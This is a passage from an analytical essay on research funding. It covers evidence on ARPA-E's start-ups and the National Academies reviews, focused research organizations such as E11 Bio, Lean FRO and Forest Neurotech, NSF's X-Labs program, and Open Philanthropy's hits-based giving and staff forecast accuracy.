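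The patent result is fairly strong for such a small group. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 3.2 times as many patents as similar companies. Start-ups funded by the renewable-energy office had no such advantage, so government money alone is unlikely to explain the result. But ARPA-E celebrates patents and its managers have influence over their teams, so some of the increase may come from companies patenting work they would otherwise have kept secret.

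Selection could explain the rest, since managers read the proposals and might have recognized inventive companies by signs that don't appear in any database. Managers favored proposals that divided reviewers, but they may have been good at finding the strong ideas among them.

ARPA-E was supposed to help risky technologies reach the point where private investors would take over, but the start-ups it funded did not clearly raise more money, survive longer or get sold more often than similar companies. Goldstein and colleagues conclude that ARPA-E did not fully solve the "valley of death" problem, in which a technology is too advanced for a research grant but too unproven for investors.

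An ARPA-E spokesperson replied in Physics Today that the study had left out start-ups that grew from university research the agency had sponsored. The objection is fair if the study is used to judge ARPA-E as a whole. By early 2016 the agency counted 36 projects that had led to new companies, and a study of companies that already existed in 2010 would miss most of them. But the omission does not change how the 25 start-ups performed. Including the university start-ups would also require comparing them with companies that grew from university research funded by other agencies.

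A better defense is that the study had too few companies to detect anything but a very large commercial advantage. In the matched sample, awardees raised an estimated 1.9 times as much venture capital as similar start-ups, but the confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 5.1 times. The finding of "no clear difference" is therefore compatible with anything from a moderate disadvantage to a very large benefit.

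If ARPA-E chose riskier technologies than the average start-up was developing, matching the average is a decent result. Goldstein made this point to Physics Today, arguing that the agency's opponents assume its high-risk projects will do worse than others and waste public money. The results of the 25 start-ups don't support that assumption. There is also little evidence in them that a few successes would be valuable enough to make up for the failures, but a sample of 25 could easily contain no such company.

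The poor performance of the rejected applicants is harder to interpret. Companies with especially difficult or expensive technologies may be the ones that apply to ARPA-E, and an award may lift them to the level of other companies, which would be a substantial treatment effect. Alternatively, managers may have turned down the companies with the worst prospects, in which case the gap reflects good selection.

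The rejected group may also have been unrepresentative. ARPA-E had published a list of unfunded projects that it considered promising, to help them find other supporters, and Goldstein and colleagues drew their rejected start-ups from that list. It covered only 18% of rejected applications, and applicants had to agree to appear on it. ARPA-E's favorable view of these companies suggests that they were better than the average rejected company, but companies that already had another investor lined up had less reason to agree to be listed.

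### Two official reviews

The National Academies' 2017 assessment of ARPA-E, which Congress requested early in the program's life, found no signs that the agency was failing. The most important features it identified were program managers' freedom, active management and a director who protects both. The committee added that these features are neither necessary nor sufficient for an agency to succeed.

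MIT Technology Review's *Scientific panel concludes ARPA-E is working* reports some early results from the agency, which had by then spent more than $1 billion on more than 500 projects. About a quarter of its teams had raised further money, about half had published papers, and about 13% of projects had earned patents.

The National Academies did not expect any of the projects to have transformed the energy industry after six years. As an explanation, they cited magnetic tape and magnetic disks, which each took about four decades to store more data per dollar than printed paper and for long periods looked unlikely to succeed. Arati Prabhakar, then DARPA's director, told the committee that there were "no viable metrics for judging success" at such an agency. The committee used papers, patents and investment anyway, because Congress wanted some account of the money.

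Accepting Prabhakar's argument completely is risky, because an agency that cannot be judged for forty years cannot learn which managers or programs to copy. Early measures can at least reveal some problems, such as a program that has produced no papers, patents, investment or useful negative results. In Goldstein and Kearney's data, a quarter of the completed projects had no paper, patent application or commercial step by the end of 2015. Those projects would have been sensible ones to examine, but their share is not a failure rate, since a large company may use a result internally without announcing it, and a failed project can still publish.

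The National Academies published their second review of ARPA-E in August 2026. Congress had asked for the review in the Energy Act of 2020, and the Energy Department paid for it. The committee's task could include recommending whether to continue or close the agency (National Academies, 2026). Two committee members had declared conflicts of interest, one through an investment firm and one through a national laboratory whose staff receive ARPA-E money.

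The committee strongly supported ARPA-E, according to *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation* (Lowry, 2026). It called for reliable funding and described the agency's organization as central to its success. It also wanted Congress to triple the annual budget of SCALEUP, which helps earlier awardees move toward commercial use, from roughly $40 million to $120 million. Few other funders support energy companies at that stage, a gap the 2020 study also found.

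The totals had grown much larger since 2017. E&E News' *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns* reports that ARPA-E had spent $4.2 billion on more than 1,700 projects, and that at least 173 companies connected with them had raised $15.2 billion from private investors. Grist reports more than 1,400 patents and says that about 40% of grants had a "crowding in" effect, in which other companies tried to develop a technology after a start-up had shown that it could work. That would be a benefit that a study of the start-ups' own finances would miss, and rivals may have taken business from the company that went first.

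Totals like these don't show how much the companies would have raised without ARPA-E. Investors might have put much of the $15.2 billion into the same companies anyway, and they had already backed more than half of the 2010 start-ups before their awards. A company can also raise a lot of money and still fail. Grist contrasts the geothermal company Fervo, which went public in 2026, with Natron Energy, which announced a $1.4 billion battery factory in 2024, could not find investors for it and closed in 2025. AAU (2026), a summary from an association of research universities that lobbies for the agency's budget, reports that 36 companies had merged, been sold or gone public by March 2026.

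The second review did compare companies that won an ARPA-E award with applicants the agency had turned down, and found that the winners went on to gain more patents and follow-on funding. This agrees with the study of the 2010 start-ups, but in that study the comparison with rejected applicants was the one that made ARPA-E look best. Awardees raised far more money than rejected applicants, but not clearly more than other similar companies. Until someone can separate the effect of an award from the manager's skill in choosing, the new result is better evidence for the agency as a whole than for any particular part of its method.

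The committee also worried about whether ARPA-E would stay bold. Over time the agency had hired more late-career managers, more from national laboratories, and fewer with only industry experience. A large majority of managers had never worked at a start-up. The committee recommended recruiting people from a wider range of backgrounds and career stages, and judging performance in ways that reward risk-taking.

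It also told ARPA-E to share more of what the agency had learned from projects that missed their milestones. If ARPA-E tolerates a failure but tells no one about it, another team may spend public money on the same mistake. Better records of stopped projects would also help outsiders judge how well the agency's managers use their power to stop projects.

ARPA-E's future is less certain than the review recommends. Its annual budget has ranged from around $200 million to $450 million, and in 2026 the Trump administration proposed cutting it by almost half. A manager who promises a team another year after a disappointing result depends on Congress to fund it.

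## Early reports from focused research organizations

ARPA-E usually funds existing teams in universities, companies or national laboratories. When no existing organization suits the work, a funder can set up a focused research organization (FRO), a nonprofit start-up with a planned end. The first FROs began in 2021, and most of the evidence about them comes from the people who founded or run them.

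### The gap between laboratories and companies

If neuroscientists needed a much cheaper way to map the connections between brain cells, chemists, microscope builders and programmers might have to work together for five years to develop it. That is too long for a university laboratory whose junior researchers need papers of their own, and a company could not easily profit from a method it gave away.

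Cheap DNA sequencing shows how valuable such a tool can be. In *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward*, Marblestone, Gamick and colleagues (2025) report that the cost of sequencing a million DNA bases fell over two decades from more than $5,000 to less than a cent, which made possible many kinds of research that nobody had anticipated. They attribute the drop to a lucky combination of government funding, academic discovery and commercial development, and hope to produce smaller advances of the same kind on purpose.

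Adam Marblestone and Anastasia Gamick run Convergent Research, a nonprofit that launches focused research organizations (FROs). For its first FROs, Convergent sought projects that 10 to 30 full-time staff could finish in three to seven years for $20 million to $50 million. It screens out projects that existing organizations could do, and its founders think most research does not need an FRO.

### How an FRO works

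A founder usually leads the organization, while Convergent provides some administration and sits on the board. Convergent tries to raise as much of the budget as possible at the start, because a fast-moving team cannot easily stop halfway to look for money. Like any grant paid at the start, this funding also makes a promise to tolerate failure more believable.

Convergent originally modeled its milestones on DARPA's, setting numerical targets years in advance. Marblestone and colleagues found these too rigid, because teams learned from failures they could not have predicted. FROs now keep a fixed overall aim but revise their near-term goals several times a year. They also have go/no-go points, at which Convergent can conclude that the premise was wrong and end the project early.

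This flexibility makes sense for the research but makes the results harder to judge. If a team can replace a target that it is about to miss, outsiders may never see a missed target. A funder could avoid this by publishing the original goals next to the revised ones.

Management has been another difficulty. Some founders struggled to make important decisions quickly, release imperfect products or manage a growing staff. Convergent now recommends executive coaches and early hires with industry experience. These execution risks matter a great deal because an FRO has only one team.

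Convergent asks each FRO to plan from the start what will happen to its work after the FRO ends. A permanent nonprofit or government body might take over the tool, or a new company might sell it. The FRO might also hand its methods to a larger research project, or publish everything and close.

### What a fixed end saves and what it costs

An FRO that spends $30 million over five years costs $6 million a year. To fund an institute of the same size permanently, a donor would need a $150 million endowment, assuming 4% is spent each year. The same money could start five FROs, and if one failed, the donor would lose at most $30 million.

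Staff at an FRO bear part of the risk. They get neither tenure nor shares in a start-up, according to MIT (2025), and their jobs end with the project. They have nothing like HHMI's two-year phase-out. An FRO's fixed end limits the funder's losses if the project fails, but it doesn't necessarily protect the staff.

Marblestone and colleagues say recruitment has nevertheless gone well, except for some senior positions where they compete with large technology companies. Their recruits include former department chairs and people who helped found major corporate laboratories. Such people can probably find another job more easily than a junior scientist whose main achievement is an unfinished tool. The later careers of junior staff from failed FROs would be a better test of the model than the number of applicants.

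Seemay Chou, a co-founder of the research company Arcadia Science, says in *Experimenting with Science and Structure in Government* (Correa, 2026) that founders of ordinary start-ups are less afraid of failure because they can start another company or find a new job. Chou thinks nonprofit research would benefit from a similar market.

A fixed end also creates a problem when the project succeeds. Software and datasets still need fixing, and researchers may hesitate to depend on a tool whose makers will soon leave. Henry Lee, in *Building Science Under Real Constraints*, draws on the experience of building an FRO to argue that philanthropists will take early risks but rarely pay to sustain the work. Government money is more plentiful but mostly goes to established kinds of institutions. Someone must then find new funding just as the original funders expect to stop paying.

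### From a thesis chapter to a dozen organizations

The proposal grew out of attempts to organize large brain-mapping projects in Edward Boyden's laboratory at MIT. Sam Rodriques, then a doctoral student there, described the new kind of organization in the last chapter of his 2019 thesis. In 2020 Marblestone interviewed scientists in dozens of other fields and found similar gaps. An essay by Rodriques and Marblestone attracted donors, and in 2021 Marblestone, Gamick and the former White House science official Tom Kalil founded Convergent.

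Daniel Correa, who heads the Federation of American Scientists, helped to promote focused research organizations when they were first proposed. In *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need* (2026), he recalls that the original proposal was aimed at federal agencies, which were not ready to try it until philanthropists had answered some basic questions.

The first two FROs, E11 Bio and Cultivarium, began in 2021. By April 2026, Convergent Research had launched ten in the United States and two in Britain. It says it has secured almost $400 million from more than 30 individuals and institutions, which would be about $33 million per FRO if they received all of it. The donors include the Wellcome Trust and Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy. Two US government agencies, ARPA-E and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, have also contributed.

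### What the first FROs have produced

Marblestone and colleagues listed the goals and main results of nine FROs in the fall of 2025. Five of them show the range:

| FRO | Goal | Result by fall 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| E11 Bio | Make maps of brain wiring a hundred times cheaper | A new method for tracing brain cells |
| Parallel Squared Technology Institute (PTI) | Make it a hundred times cheaper to measure the proteins in single cells, and more accurate | More than 27 times as many samples measured together |
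| Lean FRO | Build software for checking mathematical proofs, with help from AI | Software used by leading mathematicians and AI companies |
| EvE Bio | Make an open map of how approved drugs affect human proteins | The largest public dataset of interactions between approved drugs and human receptors |
| Forest Neurotech | Image and stimulate the human brain with ultrasound | The first functional images of a human brain from an ultrasound chip |

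E11's method gives brain cells different combinations of protein labels, which act as barcodes. It also swells the tissue so that an optical microscope can show finer detail, and uses machine learning to reconstruct the cells. Ten labels, each present or absent, would allow 1,024 combinations, so two neighboring cells would rarely look the same. Software could then follow each cell more reliably, and people would have fewer errors to correct.

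By June 2025 E11 had mapped part of a mouse hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, and planned to release the data and tool within months. This is technical progress, but the goal was to cut costs a hundredfold, and neither MIT nor Marblestone and colleagues report how much cheaper the method had become.

The instruments that measure proteins are expensive, so PTI labels samples and runs many of them at once. Correa describes the result as a 27-fold reduction in cost, but the founders' report describes a 27-fold increase in the number of samples. These are the same only if running the instrument is the whole cost.

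For example, suppose the instrument accounts for 80% of the cost of each sample and preparation for the other 20%. Sharing the instrument among 27 samples reduces the total to

0.20 + (0.80 ÷ 27) ≈ 0.23

That makes each sample about 4.3 times cheaper, not 27 times. Even with unlimited samples per run, the saving could not exceed fivefold, so PTI would also have to make preparation much cheaper to reach its original goal. The actual cost shares may be different, but any cost that does not fall will limit the saving.

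### How much AI mathematics depends on Lean

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check step by step. This is useful for AI because a model can produce a convincing proof that contains a mistake. The checker rejects the mistake without a mathematician having to read the proof, and developers can use the results to train the model.

Lean has the strongest evidence of outside use of any FRO product. Google DeepMind used it in the AI system that reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. A system from the company Harmonic used it to reach gold-medal standard in 2025. Marblestone and colleagues hope that AI will use Lean to prove that important software is free of certain flaws.

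Some AI systems rely on Lean to check their work, but others can solve hard mathematical problems without it. In 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind also reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs written in ordinary language. Lean helps most when a proof is too long or too important for people to rely on reading it.

The FRO also deserves only part of the credit for Lean. According to MIT's account, the FRO released the language, but Leonardo de Moura had started it at Microsoft Research in 2013, and Convergent came across it while looking for gaps in mathematical software. The FRO's contribution was a dedicated team. To judge how much the team added, one would have to estimate how far Lean would have developed with Microsoft, universities and volunteers alone.

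### Forest Neurotech and the first endings

Forest Neurotech, which began in 2023, was the first of these FROs to produce a large commercial spin-off. It saved months of work by using an ultrasound chip from Butterfly Network. In its March 2024 launch announcement on Business Wire, it promised to share its tools, research and discoveries with other scientists.

In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it was investing in Merge Labs, a new start-up that works on connections between brains and computers (*Investing in Merge Labs*, 2026). According to Sourcery's *Merge Labs Raises $252M from OpenAI, Bain, & Gabe Newell*, Merge raised $252 million. That is about five times the largest budget that Convergent had planned for an FRO. Merge's founders include OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Forest's chief executive, Sumner Norman. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*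 also names Tyson Aflalo, another Forest co-founder, as a major figure at Merge.

WIRED's *OpenAI Invests in Sam Altman’s New Brain-Tech Startup Merge Labs* reports that Merge is a spin-off of Forest and that Forest will continue. A spin-off is one of the endings Convergent plans for, and this one brought in far more money than donors were likely to provide. But it also put some of the nonprofit's leaders in a company whose investors expect a return. Whether the public gets what the original donors paid for depends on how much of the work Forest still releases openly.

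The investment could also mean that Forest needed charity less than it seemed to. Investors may have been willing to back ultrasound brain interfaces anyway, or they may have become interested only after Forest had shown that the technology worked. The size of the investment does not show which is true, but a record of which investors had turned the founders down before 2023 would help.

Cultivarium, which develops tools for growing and engineering unusual microbes, is taking a different route. Its tools include software that predicts from a genome what a microbe needs to grow. In April 2025 it announced Wellcome funding for tools to study fungi and archaea, another group of microbes (Business Wire). Watertown Bio reports that Cultivarium has also won a place in a British program for research contractors. Contract work could keep its tools available after the original grant ends, though it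 also makes the organization's end date less fixed.

Marblestone and colleagues wrote in 2025 of a "first wave" of transitions, but they did not name any FRO that had closed early or missed its goal. They mention changes of strategy and leadership without saying where these happened. Ten projects are too few to reveal a failure rate, but complete success would be surprising if the projects were really risky. If each had an independent 30% chance of failure, the chance of ten successes would be

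0.7¹⁰ ≈ 3%

Even the two FROs from 2021 could run until 2028 on a seven-year plan, so it is too early to expect final results from all ten. But if there are still no reported failures as more of them end, that would suggest Convergent chose safer projects than it intended or defined success too generously.

### Would the tools have appeared anyway?

Marblestone told MIT that the early tools are evidence for the model because "no other entity could have released these tools". Convergent does try to choose projects that others cannot do, but the tools don't show whether it chose correctly or whether an FRO was the best way to make them. In 2003 Paul Allen paid $100 million to start an institute that mapped gene activity in the mouse brain, and that institute became permanent.

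Nobody has published a comparison between FROs and similar projects with other kinds of funding. One place to start would be the tools described in proposals that Convergent did not fund. If other organizations built most of them within a few years, FROs would mainly be speeding up work that was going to happen anyway. If hardly any were built, Convergent's claim would be much stronger. The comparison would be imperfect, because Convergent presumably funded the better proposals, and good proposals attract other donors.

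The average FRO costs $33 million, as much as seven years of HHMI support for three of its 2024 investigators. One well-made tool might be worth more to biology than the work of three excellent laboratories, but a count of papers would miss most of its value. It would be fairer to compare how many outside researchers used each group's tools, data and findings, and what they could do as a result.

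The founders define true success as a large change across a whole field, such as the one that followed the Human Genome Project, and Marblestone thinks it should be judged over about ten years. That timescale is reasonable for a research tool, but funders and governments are already deciding whether to copy the model.

### Government-backed FROs in Britain

Convergent Research estimates that there are 100 to 200 problems suited to focused research organizations (FROs). Solving them all, at $20 million to $50 million each, would cost $2 billion to $10 billion, far more than Convergent has raised, so its founders have looked to governments for funding. By the fall of 2025, a British government program had given initial support to another FRO, Bind Research, according to Marblestone and colleagues.

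Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) asked Convergent Research to find projects that fit its research priorities. ARIA could then support a new organization where no existing one was suitable. Nearly 100 groups applied, and five entered a six-month residency to develop their plans. The stated aim in Convergent's *Announcing our new collaboration with ARIA as an Activation Partner* (2025) was to launch at least one focused research organization.

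ARIA chose two focused research organizations in April 2026, according to Convergent Research's *Meridial and Echo Labs aim to build new scientific infrastructure* (2026). Meridial received an initial £14 million to build a microscope system that can track connections between brain cells in living animals over time. Echo Labs received an initial £7 million to develop ways to measure and forecast the condition of ecosystems.

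Neither Meridial nor Echo Labs has had time to produce meaningful results. Meridial should be easier to judge, because other neuroscientists can check whether its system follows the same connections over weeks or months. Echo Labs will have to get ecologists to agree on what the "condition" of an ecosystem means before anyone can say how well it forecasts that condition.

All five teams in the residency passed the first selection and had the same preparation, so ARIA could gather useful evidence by tracking what the three unfunded teams achieve. With so few teams working on such different problems, this could not show an average effect, but it would show whether the unfunded projects continued elsewhere.

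### The US National Science Foundation's X-Labs

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) is planning a much larger program for independent research teams outside the usual university structure. It asked for advice on the program, then called Tech Labs, in December 2025. It has since renamed the program X-Labs and, in May 2026, committed $1.5 billion to it over ten years (NSF). Adam Russell, who runs X-Labs, traces its origins partly to early discussions of FROs and describes its aim as betting on teams instead of projects (Ruiz 2026, *A New Model for Science Funding*).

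The money comes in three stages, as R&D World's *NSF's $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility but leaves key questions unanswered* describes:

| Stage | Length | Money for each team |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 0 | Nine months | Up to $1.5 million |
| Phase 1 | 24 to 36 months | $10 million to $50 million a year |
| Phase 2 | 24 to 36 months | $10 million to $50 million a year |

NSF decides after each of the first two stages whether a team can continue. A team that completes all three stages could receive roughly $40 million to $300 million, so the budget could support about five to 36 such teams. At about $300 million, an X-Lab would cost several times as much as an FRO.

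Phase 0 lets NSF drop a weak team before spending at least $20 million on the next stage. Teams use it to plan their budget, governance and milestones, and Russell also expects them to make some technical progress. But nine months is a short time to test a difficult scientific idea, so the first decision may reveal more about whether a team can organize itself than about whether its idea will work.

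FROs make public goods, while NSF wants X-Labs to develop technology into commercially viable platforms ready for private investment. NSF will negotiate ownership of inventions with each team. Some X-Labs may still release their work openly, but open release is not the program's main purpose.

NSF is behind its original schedule. It first expected to select teams in the first half of 2026, according to AIP, a science-policy news service. By July it had not written the criteria for choosing which Phase 0 teams would advance. Phase 0 was due to begin in December, but as of December 3, 2026, NSF had not named any winners on the program's page and was still planning a January webinar to introduce one of the program's five topics.

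Pierre Azoulay, whose study of HHMI is the best-known evidence for funding people, is skeptical of independent institutes. In a *Science* essay summarized by Pacheco-Torgal (2026), he accepts that grants are bureaucratic and conservative but warns that such institutes can develop hierarchies and patronage of their own. Grants also give scientists several sources of money, let them move between institutions and support the training of graduate students.

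A fixed end date limits the risk that an institute will become entrenched, provided the funder enforces it. It does not address graduate training, which an organization of full-time professionals may leave to universities. Correa argues that X-Labs should supplement ordinary grants, puts their cost at about 2% of NSF's budget, and expects some of them to fail altogether.

NSF is better placed than Convergent to study the results because it will probably fund more teams and will have records on the applicants it rejects. In October 2026 it announced an Office of Metascience to study new ways of reviewing and funding research (NSF). The office could follow the teams that NSF drops after Phase 0, including what happens to their staff and whether anyone else develops their technology. It would need to arrange this before the first teams leave, because a team that has lost funding has little reason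 to keep sending reports.

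## Hits-based giving and Open Philanthropy's own records

NSF and Convergent Research each bet on one kind of organization, but a funder that practices hits-based giving will back any kind if the possible benefit is large enough to justify the odds. Holden Karnofsky, who then led the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), made the best-known case for this approach in an April 2016 essay for the organization. The funder has since published some records that help test that case, including a review of its staff's forecasts.

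### Why Karnofsky expected many good grants to fail

Karnofsky was willing to fund work with more than a 90% chance of failing. Judging grants by expected value does not automatically favor risky ones, since a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths is worth the same as certainly preventing 500. But Karnofsky thought risky grants would often have the higher expected value, partly because some of philanthropy's largest successes had begun as gambles.

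Karnofsky chose his examples of philanthropic hits for the size of their effects, leaving aside whether the effects were good. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for agricultural research that helped start the Green Revolution, which may have saved a billion people from starvation. Katharine McCormick was the only funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. Conservative donors spent heavily on changing the American legal profession, though they couldn't predict whether they would succeed.

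Philanthropists are also well placed to take risks because they don't need profits or wide public approval. Even venture capitalists, who do need profits, rely on a few enormous successes to pay for many failures.

Karnofsky concluded that a funder looking for hits should drop any rule that would systematically exclude the biggest ones, even if the rule makes sense elsewhere:

| Rule | Why Karnofsky rejected it |
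|---|---|
| Require strong evidence in advance | Gathering good evidence takes money and time, so ideas that have it are rarely neglected |
| Look for a high chance of success | A few large successes can make up for many failures |
| Follow expert opinion | Some of the best grants may be the ones that change expert opinion |
| Justify every grant fully in writing | Staff would avoid grants that are hard to explain |
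| Strictly avoid conflicts of interest | The people who best understand a neglected issue are often friends of the staff |

Funders still had to consider expert opinion. Karnofsky thought it would be a bad sign if nobody with long experience of an issue agreed with the funder. But when experts disagreed with each other, the funder had to be willing to take a side.

The rules that Karnofsky kept depend heavily on knowledge and trust. Staff should understand a field deeply, or have a close relationship with someone who does. Otherwise they may back ideas that look exciting and neglected but that better-informed funders have rejected for good reasons. They should also weigh each project's best and worst plausible outcomes.

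Karnofsky wanted as few people as possible to make each decision. At the time, he and Cari Tuna both had to approve every grant, but they hoped eventually to leave most choices to whoever knew the subject best. Where possible, he wanted to give strong leaders money with few conditions, much as people-based funding does.

### How many grants a funder needs

Suppose every grant has a 10% chance of success and the outcomes are independent. The chance that all of n grants fail is

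0.9ⁿ

If each grant independently has a 10% chance of success, the chance that all of them fail is about 35% with ten grants and about 0.5% with fifty. A funder who wants a 95% chance of at least one success needs 29 grants. If the chance of success is only 1%, fifty grants will all fail 61% of the time, and the funder needs about 300.

These figures change completely if the grants depend on the same assumption. Say that fifty projects can work only if a certain theory is true, and the theory has a 50% chance of being true. If it is, each project has a 20% chance of success. Each grant still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that all fifty fail is now

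0.5 + (0.5 × 0.8⁵⁰) ≈ 50%

Adding more grants of the same kind can never reduce this below 50%. Spreading them across several unrelated theories, each with the same odds, does help:

| How the fifty grants are related | Chance that all of them fail |
|---|---|
| All independent | 0.5% |
| Five groups of ten, each with its own theory | 5% |
| Two groups of 25, each with its own theory | 25% |
| All dependent on one theory | 50% |

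The expected number of successes is five in every row, so a funder who cares only about expected value should be indifferent among them. In practice, a funder also has to keep its donors and staff through long runs of failure, and it needs a way to find out that its theory is wrong before it has spent all the money.

Open Philanthropy did spread its money across some of its most basic assumptions. In EA Global's *Holden Karnofsky Fireside Chat (2018)*, Karnofsky explained that, by the funder's calculations, it should spend everything on farm animals instead of global health if a chicken's experience mattered 1% as much as a human's, but everything on humans if the figure were 0.001%. Open Philanthropy therefore planned to divide its money into "buckets", each with different moral assumptions. This prevents one doubtful number from determining how all the money is spent, but the grants within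 a bucket can still fail together if they rely on the same prediction about science or politics.

### Famous hits and forgotten failures

Karnofsky's historical examples, like a list of DARPA's famous successes, cannot show how often such gambles succeed. He acknowledged this problem in a footnote but thought it was limited, because he was not choosing successes from a vast number of donors. Even before making these gifts, the donors would probably have appeared on fairly short lists of the most prominent philanthropists interested in their issues.

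A small number of donors can make many grants. If fifty issues each had five prominent donors, and each donor made twenty risky grants, the three examples would have come from 5,000 attempts. But even one success as large as the Green Revolution could be enough to justify the rest, since a billion lives divided by 5,000 grants is 200,000 lives per grant.

The more serious doubt is whether the crop research would have happened without the Rockefeller Foundation. If governments would have paid for it five years later, the foundation's contribution would still be extraordinary, but much smaller than a billion lives.

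In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, Wildeford (2016) proposed measuring the success rate directly. One version would have taken the ten biggest foundations from 1975 to 2000, added up the value of their greatest successes and divided it by everything they had spent. Wildeford offered $1,500 to anyone who could answer the question and later raised the offer to $2,000.

In March 2017, a volunteer took on a more detailed plan to score 20 large foreign-aid funders on how much they relied on hits, then compare 40 of their grants without knowing which funder had made them. The project had stalled by August because most large foundations had no public digital records of their grants, and the records that did exist usually began after 2000.

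The plan would probably have missed some hits anyway, because it covered only each funder's ten largest grants, and gambles on unproven ideas often start small.

### When a failure reveals a bad bet

Wildeford also worried that a funder with poor judgment could follow the hits-based approach and end up giving almost at random. Its average grant might then do less good than a donation to a proven charity. This would be hard to detect, because most of a skilled funder's grants would fail too.

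If one funder's grants succeed 10% of the time and another's succeed 2% of the time, an observer who doesn't know which is which starts by giving each a 50% chance of being the skilled one. One failed grant should lower that estimate for the funder who made it only to 48%. Ten failures in a row should lower it to 30%, and fifty to about 1%. If each grant takes ten years to show results, an unskilled funder can therefore spend a great deal before anyone has good reason to object.

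Karnofsky proposed judging a funder by how it behaves as well as what it achieves. He calls the danger "arrogance" and lists signs of it, such as expressing certainty, jumping to conclusions, or deceiving and coercing people for the sake of a cause. A funder can take bold risks while admitting its doubts, studying the arguments against its ideas and treating people honestly.

Those standards would identify some bad funders, but a careful and honest funder can still have poor judgment. Colleagues can also apply the standards more easily than outsiders, who see little of how the funder reaches its decisions.

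### Friends, write-ups and accountability

Karnofsky worried that staff would avoid a promising grant if they expected to have trouble defending it in public. Open Philanthropy therefore had them argue for grants in internal documents, and other staff prepared the public versions after decision-makers had approved the basic ideas.

Personal relationships complicated matters further. Karnofsky lived with friends who also wanted to do as much good as possible with donations, and some staff had even closer ties to the fields they funded. Keeping such friends out of funding decisions would have meant losing some of the advice Karnofsky valued most. If a few grants provide most of the benefit, missing one for lack of a tip could do more harm than several biased decisions.

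To guard against bias, Open Philanthropy required staff to tell decision-makers about their connections, look for the best counterarguments and consult colleagues who had no personal stake. Karnofsky also promised that public write-ups would give the main arguments on both sides, the key assumptions and the process behind the decision, even if they did not persuade every reader.

In August 2017, Open Philanthropy stopped writing publicly about personal relationships with the organizations it worked with. Its internal safeguards may have kept working well, but the change made it harder for outsiders to tell whether a grant reflected good judgment or friendship.

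Relying on a close circle of advisers can make a portfolio less accountable, and also less diverse than it looks. Friends who think alike are likely to share assumptions, so ten of them may recommend fifty grants that all depend on the same mistaken theory.

Other donors can provide some outside discipline. Karnofsky said in 2018 that Open Philanthropy was very hesitant to supply more than half of any organization's budget, unless it felt unusually well placed to be the only funder holding that organization to account. Shared funding provides much less discipline if the other donors follow Open Philanthropy's lead instead of investigating for themselves.

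### How accurate the staff's forecasts were

Hits-based giving depends on estimating small probabilities. Suppose a funder can choose between a grant that is certain to prevent 500 deaths and one that it thinks has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. The two have the same expected value, but if the true chance is 2%, the risky grant prevents only 100 deaths in expectation, and the funder should have chosen the safe one.

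Open Philanthropy began making numerical forecasts about its grants in 2016 so that it could check and perhaps improve its staff's judgment. *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts* (Muehlhauser, 2016) notes that most people are overconfident without training. When they feel 90% sure, they may be right only 70% of the time, though a few hours of practice can help a lot.

Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, reviewed how predictions by Open Philanthropy staff had turned out. A typical prediction might give a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in two more European countries by a certain date. By March 2022 staff had made 2,850 predictions, and 1,345 were ready to score. Staff had marked 743 of these as true or false, and 382 of the 743 had come true.

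Prieto first looked at calibration. If staff are well calibrated, about 70% of the events they consider 70% likely will happen. Their forecasts were reasonably well calibrated below 90% confidence. Above that level, only slightly more than half the predicted events happened, but staff made only eight such predictions. Staff gave the events they considered least likely an average chance of 6%, and 12% of them happened.

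Forecasts can be well calibrated without being useful. If half of all grantees meet their goals, someone who gives every grantee a 50% chance will be perfectly calibrated but will never distinguish a strong grantee from a weak one. Resolution is the ability to separate likely events from unlikely ones. To measure it, one groups the forecasts by confidence and averages the squared differences between each group's success rate and the overall rate.

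The Brier score combines both qualities. For each forecast, let p be the stated probability and let y be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score is the average of

(p − y)²

Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while a 50% forecast always scores 0.25. Open Philanthropy's staff averaged 0.217, somewhat better than if they had forecast 50% every time.

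Resolution explains why the improvement was so small. When about half of all events happen, the Brier score is roughly 0.250, minus resolution, plus a penalty for poor calibration. Prieto put resolution at 0.037, where 0 is the worst possible and 0.250 the best. The penalty must then have been about 0.004:

0.217 ≈ 0.250 − 0.037 + 0.004

A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave half of all events a 69% chance and the other half a 31% chance would have the same resolution as Open Philanthropy's staff. The staff had a good sense of how uncertain they were, but only a modest ability to tell which events would happen. This may be partly because they made most forecasts in seconds or minutes. Prieto was unsure whether spending longer on them would be worthwhile.

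The results could also overstate how accurate staff were, because the person who made a prediction usually scored it too. Staff chose what to predict, and the scored predictions may not have been typical of the rest. About half of the forecasts covered two years or less, and only 13% covered four years or more. The longer forecasts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, perhaps because staff avoided long-range questions that seemed too hard.

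Most of Prieto's examples are forecasts about milestones, such as hiring staff or winning commitments from companies. These forecasts can show whether staff understand their grantees, but a project can meet every milestone without having much effect on the world. Other forecasts are about whether Open Philanthropy would want to renew the grant or whether a trusted expert would admire the work. Those judgments can rest on the same mistaken assumptions as the original decision to fund the project.

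Even if staff forecast hits directly, a good Brier score would not show that they can estimate the chance of a hit well. Suppose 2% of grants become hits. A forecaster who correctly gives each grant a 2% chance will score about 0.020, and one who gives each a 10% chance will score about 0.026. Both scores are much better than 0.217, yet the second forecaster overestimates the value of every grant fivefold. A more useful test would be to define a hit in advance for each risky grant, add up the forecast probabilities and compare the total with the number of actual hits.

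### A second chance for rejected NIH applicants

Open Philanthropy also tested the idea that other funders neglect risky research. In October 2016 NIH agreed to email scientists who had not won that year's Transformative Research Award, its grant for unusually risky projects, and invite them to send Open Philanthropy the same proposals. *Our 'Second Chance' Program for NIH Transformative Research Applicants* (Youngs, 2017) reports that 120 of them did so within three weeks, more than half of all the original applicants.

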